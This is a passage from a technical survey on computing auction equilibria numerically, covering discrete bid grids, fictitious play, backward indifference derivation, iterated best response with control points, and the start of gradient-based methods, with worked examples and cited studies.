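Making the types finite usually forces bidders to randomise, because each representative type has a fixed probability. A program can instead keep the types continuous and make only the actions finite, for example by allowing only bids in whole cents. Any share of types can then make a given bid, so bidders don't need to randomise.

### Jump points as the unknowns

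Suppose the permitted bids are $b_1<b_2<\dots<b_m$, with $b_1=0$, and values lie between 0 and 1. As in Athey's proof, the program can store a monotone strategy as a list of jump points $0=s_0\le s_1\le\dots\le s_m=1$. A bidder with a value between $s_{j-1}$ and $s_j$ bids $b_j$. If $s_{j-1}=s_j$, nobody bids $b_j$. Since $s_0$ and $s_m$ are fixed, the program only has to find $m-1$ numbers to determine a strategy.

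Rivals' strategies affect a bidder only through the probability of each bid. Suppose $n$ bidders draw their values independently from $F$ and use the same jump points, and a fair draw settles ties. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show, following a 1989 paper by Michael Chwe, that the bid $b_j$ then wins with probability

$$W_j=\frac{F(s_j)^n-F(s_{j-1})^n}{n\,\big(F(s_j)-F(s_{j-1})\big)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that $b_j$ is the highest bid in the auction, and the denominator is the expected number of bidders who make that bid. If nobody else bids $b_j$, both are zero, and the bid wins with probability $F(s_j)^{n-1}$.

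With two bidders, the probability of winning is the average of $F(s_{j-1})$ and $F(s_j)$, because a bidder always beats a lower bid and wins half of all ties.

The expected payoff from bidding $b_j$ at value $v$ is $(v-b_j)W_j$, a straight line in $v$ that is steeper for higher bids. At a jump point, the two neighbouring bids must be equally good. If one were strictly better, it would also be better for values just on the other side of the jump. When bidders use every bid up to some maximum, each jump point therefore satisfies

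$$(s_j-b_j)\,W_j=(s_j-b_{j+1})\,W_{j+1}.$$

This gives one equation per unknown. Since two lines cross only once, indifference at the jump points also means that a bidder with any other value can't gain by switching to another bid in use. The program still has to check the bids that nobody uses.

### Bids in steps of 1/6

Take the auction with two bidders and uniform values on $[0,1]$, and allow only bids that are multiples of 1/6. Suppose bidders use 0, 1/6 and 1/3, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two jump points. The bids win with probabilities $x/2$, $(x+y)/2$ and $(y+1)/2$, so the indifference conditions, multiplied by two, are

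$$x\cdot x=\big(x-\tfrac16\big)(x+y),\qquad \big(y-\tfrac16\big)(x+y)=\big(y-\tfrac13\big)(y+1).$$

The first equation simplifies to $x(6y-1)=y$. Expanding the second and substituting this leaves $\frac23y-\frac13=0$, so $y=1/2$ and $x=1/4$. In equilibrium, bidders with values below 1/4 bid 0, those between 1/4 and 1/2 bid 1/6, and those above 1/2 bid 1/3. Nobody gains by bidding more than 1/3, since even a bidder with value 1 expects $\frac23\cdot\frac34=\frac12$ from bidding 1/3 and gets the same by bidding 1/2 and winning for certain.

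If the steps are 1/4, there is a single jump point $s$ between bids of 0 and 1/4. It satisfies $s^2=(s-\frac14)(s+1)$, which gives $s=1/3$.

| Bid step | Jump points | Highest bid | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| 1/6 | 0.250, 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.281 |
| 1/10 | 0.146, 0.316, 0.545, 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.314 |
| None (bids of $v/2$) | None | 0.500 | 0.333 |

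The equilibrium differs from $v/2$ rounded to the nearest permitted bid. With steps of 1/6, rounding would put the jumps at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the highest types would bid 1/2. In each of these examples the equilibrium strategy is furthest from $v/2$ at a value of 1, where it is a full step below. Revenue is also lower than in the continuous auction. The strategy with steps of 1/6 has ε = 0 among the permitted bids but an interim ε of 1/6 if bidders can bid any amount.

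### Fictitious play

With more bids or more complicated payoffs, the indifference conditions become a large system of polynomial equations. Rabinovich, Naroditskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Computing pure Bayesian-Nash equilibria in games with finite actions and continuous types*, avoid solving it by adapting *fictitious play*, an old method in which players repeatedly respond to the average of everybody's past behaviour. Their version covers symmetric games in which types are independent single numbers and a player's payoff depends on their own type and on everybody's actions. All such games have a symmetric equilibrium without randomisation. When payoffs are linear in the type, as in most single-item auctions, the method works as follows:

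1. Start with a belief, which is a probability for each action of a rival.
2. For each action, compute the expected payoff against this belief as a straight line in the type.
3. Find the highest line at each type. The points where the highest line changes are the jump points of the best response.
4. Compute how often a player who uses this best response takes each action.
5. Average these frequencies into the belief, giving equal weight to every round so far.
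6. Turn the belief into a strategy and compute its ε. Stop if ε is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

In the auction with steps of 1/6, suppose the program starts from the belief that the rival always bids 0. A bid of 0 then yields $v/2$ and a bid of 1/6 yields $v-1/6$, so the best response switches from 0 to 1/6 at $v=1/3$. Averaging this response with the starting belief gives a new belief that the rival bids 0 with probability 2/3 and 1/6 with probability 1/3, and the next response switches at $v=0.278$. After nine rounds, the believed frequencies are 33% for a bid of 0, 47% for 1/6 and 20% for 1/3, compared with 25%, 25% and 50% in equilibrium. Progress is slow because the starting belief still makes up a tenth of the average. Some variants of the method give recent rounds more weight.

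Step 6 is needed because a belief specifies only how often players take each action, and many strategies lead to the same frequencies. The program sorts the actions by the slopes of their lines and assigns the lowest types to the action with the flattest line until that action's share is used up, then the next types to the next action, and so on. Frequencies of 25%, 25% and 50% give a strategy that jumps at 1/4 and 1/2.

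An example from Rabinovich and colleagues shows why the latest best response can't serve as the answer. Two identical items are for sale in separate second-price auctions. A bidder can bid 0 or 1 in each, and winning both items is worth 1.4 times as much as winning one. Bidders with middling values want to bid 1 for only one item, preferably the one that attracts fewer rivals. The best response sends all of them to one item in one round and to the other in the next. The average settles at an even split, which step 6 turns into two adjacent ranges of types, one for each item.

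Rabinovich and colleagues prove that if the beliefs converge, some equilibrium strategy produces the limiting frequencies. If none did, every best response to beliefs near the limit would pull the average away from it. The pull in round $t$ is proportional to $1/t$, and these fractions sum to infinity, so the beliefs could not stay there. Rabinovich and colleagues also prove that when beliefs converge, the ex ante ε of the converted strategy falls to zero. However, no theorem guarantees that beliefs converge in games of this type. Small changes between rounds are not evidence of convergence, because the weight on each new round shrinks anyway, so the program tests ε directly.

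Their experiments used two simultaneous second-price auctions with 2, 5 or 10 bidders and 2, 5 or 10 permitted bids in each auction. They varied how much winning both items was worth and ran each setting from 30 random starting beliefs for up to 5,000 rounds. Nearly all runs reached a small ε. In most cases, ε fell below 1% of the best-response payoff within a couple of hundred rounds, but a few runs had not reached that level after 2,500. The published running times average only the fastest 15 of the 30 runs, which makes the method look faster than it was on average, although a user could start several runs in parallel and keep the first to finish.

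With two bidders and two permitted bids, the results matched an exact solution. Different starting beliefs led to the same strategy whenever there were two permitted bids or winning both items was worth at least the sum of their separate values. All these values of ε apply to the game restricted to the permitted bids, and according to Bosshard and colleagues, Rabinovich and colleagues claim no more than that.

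### Choosing the jump points and solving for the bids

Fictitious play takes the list of bids as given. The backward indifference derivation algorithm from *Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* instead fixes one bidder's jump points and works out which bids fit them. Its purpose is to approximate the continuous equilibrium of a first-price auction in which bidders have different priors, without solving differential equations. Au (2014), in *Topics in Computational Advertising*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the steps in full:

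1. Guess the highest bid and assign it to every bidder's highest values.
2. Choose one bidder as the reference and divide that bidder's range of values into small steps.
3. Move the reference bidder's jump point down by one step. Find the next lower bid, and the other bidders' jump points, that make every bidder indifferent between the two bids.
4. Repeat until the values or bids reach the bottom.
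5. Compare the lowest bid with its required value, adjust the guess for the highest bid, and start again.

Let $b$ be the current bid and $w_j$ bidder $j$'s current upper limit, so that $j$ bids $b$ or less at values up to $w_j$. In step 3 the program looks for a lower bid $b'$ and new jump points $v_j$ such that, for every bidder $i$,

$$(v_i-b')\prod_{j\ne i}F_j(v_j)=(v_i-b)\prod_{j\ne i}F_j(w_j).$$

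With $N$ bidders there are $N$ equations. Once the reference bidder's jump point is fixed, there are also $N$ unknowns.

The products are this simple because Au changes the tie rule so that everyone who ties for the highest bid wins the item or an equivalent. Ties should not matter in the continuous limit, but this rule creates spurious equilibria in the finite game. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2021), in *The importance of being discrete*, point out one in which everyone bids zero, whatever their value, because everyone then wins for free. Au's procedure avoids this particular equilibrium by requiring every bidder to use every bid.

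The uniform auction with two bidders shows how the algorithm depends on the highest bid. Both bidders have the same jump points, and the equation reduces to

$$b'v=bw-v(w-v).$$

With steps of 1/4 in value, a highest bid of 3/8 leads to bids of 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8, each exactly half the lowest value at which a bidder makes it. In general, with steps of width $h$, the correct highest bid is $(1-h)/2$, which approaches the continuous auction's 1/2 as the steps shrink.

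If the highest bid is too high by $e$, the equation carries this error down through every step, so the bid at values just below $w$ is too high by $e/w$. The error grows as $w$ falls, as in backward shooting. With steps of 0.01, the computed bids exceed the bidders' values below about 0.1, even when the calculation starts from 1/2, the true highest bid of the continuous auction. This does not contradict the published convergence proof, because the problem starts at a value of about $\sqrt h$, which goes to zero as the steps shrink.

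In Au's test on the same auction, bids approached the bidders' full values if the guess of the highest bid was too high and fell towards minus infinity if it was too low, so the program can use this to correct the guess. Au also tested the algorithm on auctions in which bidders' values cover different ranges, and it matched Kaplan and Zamir's exact solution. Other tests covered auctions with three bidders and with bidders who differ in their attitudes to risk. The proof does not cover the search for the highest bid, so these tests are the main evidence for the complete method.

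### Guessing the top type's payoff

If all bidders share the same prior and the permitted bids are fixed, a search over a single number is enough. The algorithm of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues searches over the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with value 1:

1. Guess this payoff and call it $U$. Start with the highest permitted bid and the value $s=1$.
2. Check whether the bid would give a bidder with value $s$ more than $U$ if no rival type shared it. If not, nobody uses this bid, and the program moves to the next lower one.
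3. Otherwise, find the jump point below $s$ at which the bid gives exactly $U$ to a bidder with value $s$. The lower this jump point, the more rivals make the same bid and the less the bid is worth.
4. Compute the payoff from this bid at the new jump point. This becomes the new $U$, the jump point becomes the new $s$, and the program moves to the next lower bid.
5. At the end, look at the lower limit of the types that bid zero, which should be 0. If it is above 0, the guess was too high. If it is 0, the guess was correct or too low. Halve the range of possible guesses accordingly and repeat.

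Step 3 fails if the bid is worth more than $U$ for every jump point down to the bid itself. The program then sets all remaining jump points as low as possible, so the last one is 0.

With two bidders, uniform values and steps of 1/6, guessing 0.50 rules out all bids from 1/2 up. The bid of 1/3 then has to satisfy $\frac23\cdot\frac{1+y}{2}=\frac12$, so $y=1/2$. The payoff at that value is $\frac16\cdot\frac34=\frac18$, and $\frac13\cdot\frac{1/2+x}{2}=\frac18$ gives $x=1/4$. Two wrong guesses are shown for comparison:

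| Guess | Jump from 1/3 to 1/2 | Jump from 1/6 to 1/3 | Jump from 0 to 1/6 | Lower limit of the zero bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.920 | 0.455 | Step 3 fails | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.52 | None | 0.560 | 0.339 | 0.118 |

For a bidder with value 1 to get a payoff of 0.52, bidders with values below 0.118 would have to bid less than zero. A payoff of 0.48 is too low because a bidder with value 0.455 could then always earn more than their target payoff by bidding 1/6.

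Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that with uniform values the top type's payoff is always $1/n$. Along each step of the strategy, the payoff rises with the value at a rate equal to the probability of winning. With two bidders, the step between jump points $s_{j-1}$ and $s_j$ adds $(s_j-s_{j-1})\frac{s_{j-1}+s_j}{2}=\frac{s_j^2-s_{j-1}^2}{2}$. The steps sum to 1/2, whatever the permitted bids. Chwe used this to describe the equilibrium for uniform values and evenly spaced bids, and the search extends the method to any prior and any list of bids.

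Most of the correctness proof shows that the computed jump points change continuously with the guess, so repeatedly halving the range converges to a guess whose lower limit is barely above 0. Moving that limit to 0 then changes payoffs only slightly. The proof also shows, without the fixed-point theorem that Athey needed, that an approximate equilibrium exists.

The result is an interim ε-equilibrium of the game with the permitted bids. The number of calculations grows polynomially with the number of bidders, the number of bids and the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Earlier algorithms could take time exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. However, the worst-case guarantee requires a very small tolerance. With two bidders, six bids in steps of 1/6 and ε = 0.001, it is around $10^{-225}$, which takes about 750 halvings and numbers with more than 200 digits. A looser tolerance is clearly enough in small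 examples like this one, but a program that uses it has to measure ε separately.

### When values are discrete too

In laboratory auctions, experimenters usually restrict both values and bids to a finite list and compare the results with the continuous theory. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon ask whether this is justified. In their model, values and bids are whole numbers from 0 to a maximum $x$, and all values are equally likely. They consider two tie rules, a fair draw and one under which all tied bidders lose.

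In the first-price auction with two bidders and an even number of values, the finite steps hardly matter, since bidding half one's value, rounded down, is an equilibrium under either tie rule. With an odd number of values and ties broken by a fair draw, there is no symmetric equilibrium without randomisation once $x$ is at least 10. With three or more bidders and the rule that tied bidders lose, such an equilibrium exists only if the number of bidders is very large, about 70 even with only 100 possible values.

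The *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder wins, has no symmetric equilibrium without randomisation once $x$ is at least 10, whatever the tie rule and the number of bidders. With two bidders and the rule that tied bidders lose, the argument needs only the three highest values. In a symmetric equilibrium the bid can rise by at most 1 from one value to the next, which leaves three possibilities:

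- If the top two values share a bid, a bidder with value $x$ who bids 1 more beats at least two more of the $x+1$ possible values. This is worth at least $2x/(x+1)$, which is more than the cost of 1.
- If the top three values make three different bids, a bidder with value $x$ who bids 1 less saves 1 and loses only $x/(x+1)$.
- If the top value bids alone and the next two share a bid, a bidder with value $x-1$ gains by bidding 1 more.

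A pure-strategy equilibrium would need the gain from bidding 1 more to balance the cost, which is impossible here because the number of values assigned to each bid must be whole. With continuous values, the points where the bid jumps can move until the gain and cost balance. For example, with two bidders, uniform values on $[0,1]$ and bids in steps of 1/6, the all-pay auction has an equilibrium in which bidders bid 0 below 1/2, 1/6 from 1/2 to 2/3, and 1/3 above 2/3. The equilibrium therefore fails to exist because finite bids are combined with finite values.

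Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon solved small auctions by computer to see whether asymmetric equilibria might survive. A bidder with ten possible values and ten possible bids has ten billion strategies, so they first deleted dominated ones. In the two-bidder all-pay auction, they found a pure-strategy equilibrium with 6 or 9 possible values but none with 7 or 8.

They conclude that several experimental papers tested predictions that do not apply to the games played in the laboratory. In one of these, Noussair and Silver (2006) ran an all-pay experiment with six bidders and 1,000 possible values, and relied on the large number of values to justify using the continuous theory.

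Losing an exact equilibrium can matter very little, though. In the first-price auction with two bidders, values from 0 to 100 and ties broken by a fair draw, bidding half one's value, rounded down, is not an equilibrium. But only the type with value 100 can gain by changing its bid, and it would earn 49.99 by bidding 49, compared with 49.75 by bidding 50. In the all-pay auction with two bidders, the same values and the rule that tied bidders lose, if both bid $v^2/200$, rounded to the nearest whole number, no type can gain as much as 1 by changing its bid.

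The continuous strategy is a poor guide when neighbouring values make bids many steps apart, however finely spaced the allowed bids look. This happens in the all-pay auction with ten bidders. If values are whole numbers from 0 to 50, the continuous theory prescribes a bid of 45 at a value of 50 and about 37 at 49. A bidder with value 50 can therefore drop to 38 and still beat everyone with a lower value, which saves 7 if tied bidders lose. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of an online solver for discrete auctions report that the exact equilibrium of this auction involves randomising over a very large range of bids.

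An experimenter can also choose the lists of values and bids so that the continuous prediction holds exactly. For a first-price auction with $n$ bidders and uniform values, Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon make the values multiples of $n$ and the bids multiples of $n-1$, and let nobody win a tie. With three bidders, the values are 0, 3, 6 and so on, the bids are 0, 2, 4 and so on, and bidding two thirds of one's value is an equilibrium. Permitting even one more bid between two of these destroys the equilibrium, because a bidder who was bidding just above the new bid can switch to it, pay less and win as often.

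## Repeated best responses within a chosen family of strategies

A program can also leave both types and actions continuous and limit the shape of the strategies instead. Most programs of this kind use *iterated best response*, which treats an equilibrium as a fixed point. Consider the map that turns any set of strategies into the players' best responses to them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that this map leaves unchanged. The search goes as follows:

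1. Start with some strategies, such as bidding one's full value.
2. Compute each player's best response to the others' current strategies.
3. Move each strategy part of the way, from $s$ to $(1-w)s+w\,\mathrm{BR}(s)$, where $\mathrm{BR}(s)$ is the best response and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Stop if no player could gain much by switching to the best response, and otherwise return to step 2.

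A weight of 1 is a full step, and using a smaller weight is called *damping*. A damped step leaves the strategies unchanged exactly when $\mathrm{BR}(s)=s$, so damping affects whether the search converges but doesn't add or remove equilibria.

### Full steps and partial steps

Take the market from the duopoly example, where the price is 2 minus total output and costs are private and uniform on $[0,1]$, and add a third firm. If each firm produces $\bar q$ on average, a firm with cost $c$ does best to produce $1-\bar q-c/2$. Only $\bar q$ changes from round to round, and a full step replaces it with $0.75-\bar q$. The equilibrium is 0.375, but a search that starts at 0.25 alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 forever, because all three firms raise output together when it is low and cut it together when it is high.

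With weight $w$, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium value of 0.375 by $1-2w$. A weight of 0.5 therefore reaches the equilibrium in one round, while a weight of 0.05 removes only 10% of the error per round. With $n$ firms the factor is $1-w(n+1)/2$, so the search converges only if $w$ is below $4/(n+1)$. Full steps ($w=1$) converge for two firms, but nine firms need a weight below 0.4.

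Full steps can also fail in auctions. Suppose two bidders with uniform values on $[0,1]$ start by bidding their full value up to 0.5 and $0.25+v/2$ above that. The best response is to bid $v/2$ for values below 0.854 and $v/2+0.125$ for higher ones. Two full steps later, everyone with a value above 0.617 bids just over 0.427. From then on, the best response is to bid slightly more than this common bid, so each round raises it by only the smallest amount the program allows. With half steps, the largest distance between the strategy and the equilibrium $v/2$ falls from 0.25 to 0.19, 0.125 and 0.08 in the first three rounds.

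### Piecewise-linear strategies

Every best response in this auction example is piecewise linear. This is because a uniform prior and a piecewise-linear rival strategy make the probability of winning piecewise linear in the bid. The expected payoff is then piecewise quadratic in the bid, and the peak of each quadratic moves linearly with the bidder's own value. Reeves and Wellman (2004), in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, prove for a class of games that the best response to piecewise-linear strategies is piecewise linear. Their proof provides a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it.

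In such games, no strategy outside the piecewise-linear family is a better reply than the best one within it, so a small ε within the family also holds in the original game. Reeves and Wellman iterated their algorithm and recovered the known equilibria of first-price and second-price auctions. They also found new equilibria, for instance in a second-price auction between spiteful bidders. They did not determine for which games the iteration converges.

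### Multiples of the true value

Other families are smaller and easier to search, but they can exclude the equilibrium. *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games* (Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) studies games whose payoffs come from a simulator instead of a formula. A few numbers describe each strategy, and the program searches for a best response by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point, but less and less often. According to Bosshard and colleagues, the family used for auctions consists of strategies that bid a fixed multiple of the bidder's value. The search for a best response is guaranteed to converge in the limit, but not in finite time.

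In the earlier example of two bidders with values uniform on $[1,2]$, the exact equilibrium is to bid $(1+v)/2$. If bidders can choose only a multiple of their value, the equilibrium is to bid $0.737v$, and a program that considers only multiples would report ε = 0. In the original game, a bidder with value 1 never wins with this strategy and could gain 0.024 by bidding 0.868. The seller's expected revenue is 1.23 under the restricted strategies and 1.33 in the exact equilibrium, so relying on the program would underestimate revenue by about 8%.

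### Polynomials

The polynomial strategies of Guo and colleagues can be refined by raising the degree. Their smallest worked example uses straight lines. Two players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ between 0 and 10, and player $i$ gets $\theta_i a_1a_2-a_i^2$, where the type $\theta_i$ is uniform between −1 and 1. If the other player's average action is $m$, the best action is $\theta m/2$ for positive types and 0 for negative ones. The best straight line is $\frac m8(1+\theta)$, which gives type 0 too high an action and type 1 only half the best one. Both responses average $m/8$, so with either one the average action shrinks by a factor of eight per round towards the only equilibrium, where everyone chooses 0. Repeated best responses within a family that contains the equilibrium can therefore converge to it even if the family fits the best responses along the way quite badly.

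Straight-line strategies do worse in an example from *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces* (Tao and Xu, 2025), where a player's permitted actions can depend on its type and on what the others do. Two firms sell the same good, and each firm's type $\theta$, between 1 and 2, is the amount of a resource it needs per unit of output. Together they may use 50 units of the resource, and each firm has to respect this limit on average over the other's types. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm produces $25/\theta$ and so always uses exactly 25 units, which means the firms never exceed the limit.

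No straight line matches this curve, and when both firms use the best straight lines, a firm with $\theta=1.5$ faces a 0.58 probability that the limit is broken, although it respects the limit on average. Still using straight lines, Tao and Xu reduce the highest probability of a breach to 0.04 by applying the limit to the average of the worst 5% of cases. Polynomials of higher degree approach $25/\theta$. If every player always has some action that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, any limit of the polynomial equilibria as the degree rises is an equilibrium of the original game, though it may not be the only one. In this example, one firm producing $R/\theta$ and the other $(50-R)/\theta$ is also an equilibrium for any $R$ between 20 and 30.

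### Constrained strategic equilibrium

Armantier, Florens and Richard (2008) give a more general result in *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games*. They define a *constrained strategic equilibrium* as a set of strategies from a given family such that no player can gain, on average over types, by switching to another strategy in that family. They then consider growing families $S^1\subset S^2\subset\dots$ that together come arbitrarily close to every strategy in a larger set $S$.

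Suppose the constrained equilibria $s^k$ converge to a limit $s$. Take any alternative strategy $t_i$ for player $i$, and pick strategies $t_i^k$ from the successive families that converge to it. For every $k$, the constrained equilibrium gives

$$\tilde u_i(s^k)\ \ge\ \tilde u_i(t_i^k,\,s_{-i}^k),$$

where $\tilde u_i$ is the payoff averaged over all types. If these average payoffs are continuous in the strategies, the inequality also holds in the limit, so $t_i$ is no better than $s_i$ and $s$ is an equilibrium. If $S$ is compact, some subsequence always converges. Bounded monotone strategies form a compact set, and so do functions whose total movement up and down stays below a fixed limit. Strategies that switch back and forth ever more rapidly lie outside such sets, so the theorem doesn't cover games that need them.

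Armantier and colleagues apply the theorem to first-price auctions, where average payoffs are not continuous over all monotone strategies because an arbitrarily small increase in a bid can break a tie. The proof still works if the limit strategies are strictly increasing, because ties then have probability zero. Users should therefore check that the computed strategies don't develop flat stretches as the family grows.

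Their program doesn't iterate best responses. It solves the first-order conditions for all the coefficients at once, using simulated averages for the payoffs. In an auction, a simulated winning probability jumps whenever a bid passes one of the sampled rival bids, so the program smooths it first. To decide when the family is large enough, Armantier and colleagues propose five measures:

- how much the strategies changed when the family last grew
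- how far the strategies are from satisfying the first-order conditions
- the distance between each strategy and its best response among all strategies, including those outside the family
- how much a player would gain by switching to that best response
- the distance between the true prior and a prior under which the computed strategies would be an exact equilibrium

As an example of the fifth measure, suppose a program returns $0.48v$ for two bidders with uniform values. This is the exact equilibrium of a slightly different auction, in which the distribution function is $v^{0.923}$ instead of $v$. The first measure is the weakest, because strategies can stop changing if the larger family adds nothing useful.

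They tested the method on auctions with four bidders, using piecewise-linear strategies with up to 16 pieces. When all four bidders drew values from the same bell-shaped prior, two pieces were enough to reduce the possible gain from deviating to 0.1% of expected profit. With 16 pieces, the expected profit matched the exact equilibrium to four digits. In the second auction, where two of the bidders had a more favourable prior, the method took 67 seconds, compared with 394 for a program that solved the differential equations, and came closer to equilibrium on every measure they compared. That comparison predates Fibich and Gavish's boundary-value method. In the third auction, bidders competed for four identical units and each had a two-dimensional type. The differential-equation approach doesn't apply to this auction because the first-order conditions have no explicit form, but their method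 solved it in 241 seconds.

### Two local bidders and one global bidder

The most detailed study of iterated best response is by Bosshard and colleagues, who split the work into a fast search and a separate verification that measures ε in the original game. They developed the search on the three-bidder, two-item auction mentioned earlier, known as *local-local-global*. Each local bidder values its single item at between 0 and 1, and the global bidder values the pair at between 0 and 2. The local bidders win if their bids add up to more than the global bidder's.

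Under the four payment rules in the tests, winning local bidders together pay what the global bidder bid, and the rules differ only in how they split this payment. Each local bidder therefore has a reason to bid less so that the other pays more. Suppose the split is proportional to the bids, the local bidders bid 0.6 and 0.4, and the global bidder bids 0.8. The first local bidder pays 0.48, but would still win with a bid of 0.5 and pay only about 0.44. The global bidder can do no better than bid its full value, so if both local bidders use the same strategy, the program only has to find one function.

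The program stores this function as bids at *control points*, a list of values between 0 and 1, and connects the bids with straight lines. In each round, it looks for the best bid at every control point. To evaluate a bid, it averages the payoff over a large sample of the rivals' values (the *Monte Carlo* method). It starts from truthful bids, and a different start could lead to a different equilibrium. As in most earlier work, local bidders can bid only on the item they want, so the resulting ε doesn't account for bids on other bundles.

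Bosshard and colleagues combined the four payment rules with four priors and ran each of the 16 cases 50 times. In eight of the cases, the two local bidders had identical values with probability 1/2 and independent values otherwise. The target interim ε was 0.00001 in all 800 runs.

### Noise at a single control point

The first version used 160 control points and 200,000 random draws per evaluation, and failed to reach that target. One badly placed bid is enough to make an interim ε too large, and that bid also enters the rival's calculation in the next round. Adding control points can make the result worse, because each one may introduce a large error.

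The two-bidder first-price auction shows how hard the target is to meet. A bidder with value 0.5 should bid 0.25, and bidding about 0.002 too much lowers the expected payoff by 0.00001. With 200,000 random draws, the estimated payoff of a single bid has a standard error of about 0.0003, which is too large to show which of the two bids is better if the program evaluates them with separate samples.

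*Importance sampling* reduces the noise by drawing more of the cases that affect the payoff estimate. If local bidder 1 bids 0.1 and local bidder 2 bids 0.3, they win only if the global bidder's value is below 0.4, which happens one time in five. Otherwise their payoff is zero, so the program draws the global bidder's value only between 0 and 0.4 and multiplies the resulting payoff by 0.2. This helped, but some runs still failed.

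*Quasi-random numbers* cover the range of values more evenly than random ones, which tend to form clumps. With this addition all 800 runs reached the target, so Bosshard and colleagues measured later gains from this version:

| Version of the search | Average rounds | Average seconds | Speed-up so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling and quasi-random numbers | 8.9 | 950.5 | 1 |
| Common random numbers added | 8.4 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
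| Adaptive damping added | 5.9 | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| Pattern search added | 5.9 | 15.0 | 63.2 |
| Adaptive control points added | 6.1 | 4.7 | 203.1 |

The largest gain came from *common random numbers*, the practice of evaluating all candidate bids on the same sample. A draw that is unusually favourable to one bid tends to favour nearby bids too, so most of the noise cancels when the program compares them. In the first-price example, this lowers the standard error of the difference between the two bids from 0.0004 to 0.00004. In the local-local-global auction, 10,000 draws were enough instead of 200,000.

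### Adjusting the steps and the control points

The early versions moved halfway to the best response at every control point. *Adaptive damping* chooses a separate weight for each point from its current utility loss $\ell$:

$$w=0.2+0.5\cdot\frac2\pi\arctan\!\Big(\frac{\ell}{2\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target. A point that loses ten times the target moves 64% of the way, one that loses exactly the target moves 35%, and one that loses nothing has a weight of 20%. The strategy covers most of the distance quickly and then avoids overshooting.

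*Pattern search* finds the best bid at a control point by comparing the current bid with its neighbours. It moves to a neighbour if that is better, and otherwise halves the spacing. Bosshard and colleagues limit it to 12 steps, counting a move as two and a halving as one. The search is therefore coarse in early rounds, when the strategy will change anyway, and precise near the end. Unlike the method it replaced, pattern search also works when a bidder submits several bids at once.

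With *adaptive control points*, the program starts with 10 evenly spaced points and adds 30 more, one at a time, where it estimates that the best response curves most. These 40 points worked as well as the earlier 160.

The 203-fold gain applies to the core of the search, without verification. Verification starts once the loss at the control points falls below 80% of the target. The program then computes a more precise best response on a dense, even grid, and returns to the fast loop if the loss there is too large. The complete procedure, including verification, took a median of 107 seconds.

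The equilibrium strategies in all 16 cases have known formulas, and the computed strategies were always within 0.0039 of them. One published formula initially did not match the program's results. Bosshard and colleagues contacted the researchers who had published it, and they confirmed a mistake and supplied the correct formula.

### Six bidders and eight items

To test the method on a larger auction, Bosshard and colleagues designed one with four local and two global bidders. Its eight items, labelled A to H, form a circle. Each local bidder wants one of two overlapping pairs, such as AB or BC, and each global bidder wants one of two opposite halves, such as ABCD or EFGH. Every bidder has a separate value for each of its two bundles. A strategy therefore maps two values to two bids, so the control points form a two-dimensional grid.

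They solved this auction for two payment rules, first-price and *VCG-nearest*. Under VCG-nearest, each winner's reference payment is the loss its presence causes the other bidders. The rule chooses payments as close to these references as possible, provided that no group of bidders would have paid the seller more.

| Payment rule | Bound on ε | Search, core-hours | Search and verification, core-hours |
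|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.0097 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| First-price | 0.0019 | 82.6 | 197.8 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0091 | 38.0 | 158.4 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0019 | 959.7 | 3,920.7 |

Making ε about five times smaller took 62 times as much computing under the first-price rule and 25 times as much under VCG-nearest. The VCG-nearest runs still took more computing than the first-price runs, because the program has to solve an optimisation problem to find the payments. Importance sampling and adaptive control points were not yet available for two-dimensional strategies, so these times could be reduced.

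The strategies include behaviour that a simpler family would have excluded. Under VCG-nearest, a global bidder that values one bundle highly and the other modestly bids above its value on the second. Suppose it wins ABCD while two local bidders win EF and GH. Its high bid on EFGH raises the local bidders' reference payments, so they cover more of the total and the global bidder pays less. A program that only scaled down true values could not find this overbidding. Under the first-price rule, local bidders bid almost nothing on a bundle they value little, because they can sometimes win it cheaply when others bid high on the remaining items.

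In larger auctions, the amount of computation grows mostly with the number of bundles each bidder bids on. The more precise first-price run used a grid of 50 by 50, or 2,500 control points. A third bundle at the same spacing would require 125,000, and the program would have to search over three bids at each of them. The number of bidders is a smaller obstacle. In a first-price auction of one item, for instance, only the highest rival bid matters, however many rivals there are.

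## Gradient-based search

Iterated best response searches for the best bid at every control point in every round, which takes a lot of computation when each bidder has several values and bids. *Gradient ascent* avoids that search. The program represents each player's strategy as a list of numbers, estimates how the player's expected payoff would change if each number changed slightly, and moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises that payoff. All players take these steps at the same time, against each other's current strategies, and repeat them thousands of times.

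In many games, a program can easily estimate the gradient by drawing types at random, differentiating the payoff for each draw and averaging the results. This procedure gives the wrong answer in auctions, but it works in the duopoly. There, a firm with cost $c$ that produces $q$ against a rival's output $q'$ earns $q(2-c-q'-q)$. The derivative, $2-c-q'-2q$, averages to $2-c-\bar q-2q$, which is the derivative of the expected profit. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger smooth game, in which traders buy shares over several periods and drive up the price for one another. The game has exactly one equilibrium, and the paper gives conditions under which traders who all learn at once reach it.

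### The gain that the sampled derivative misses

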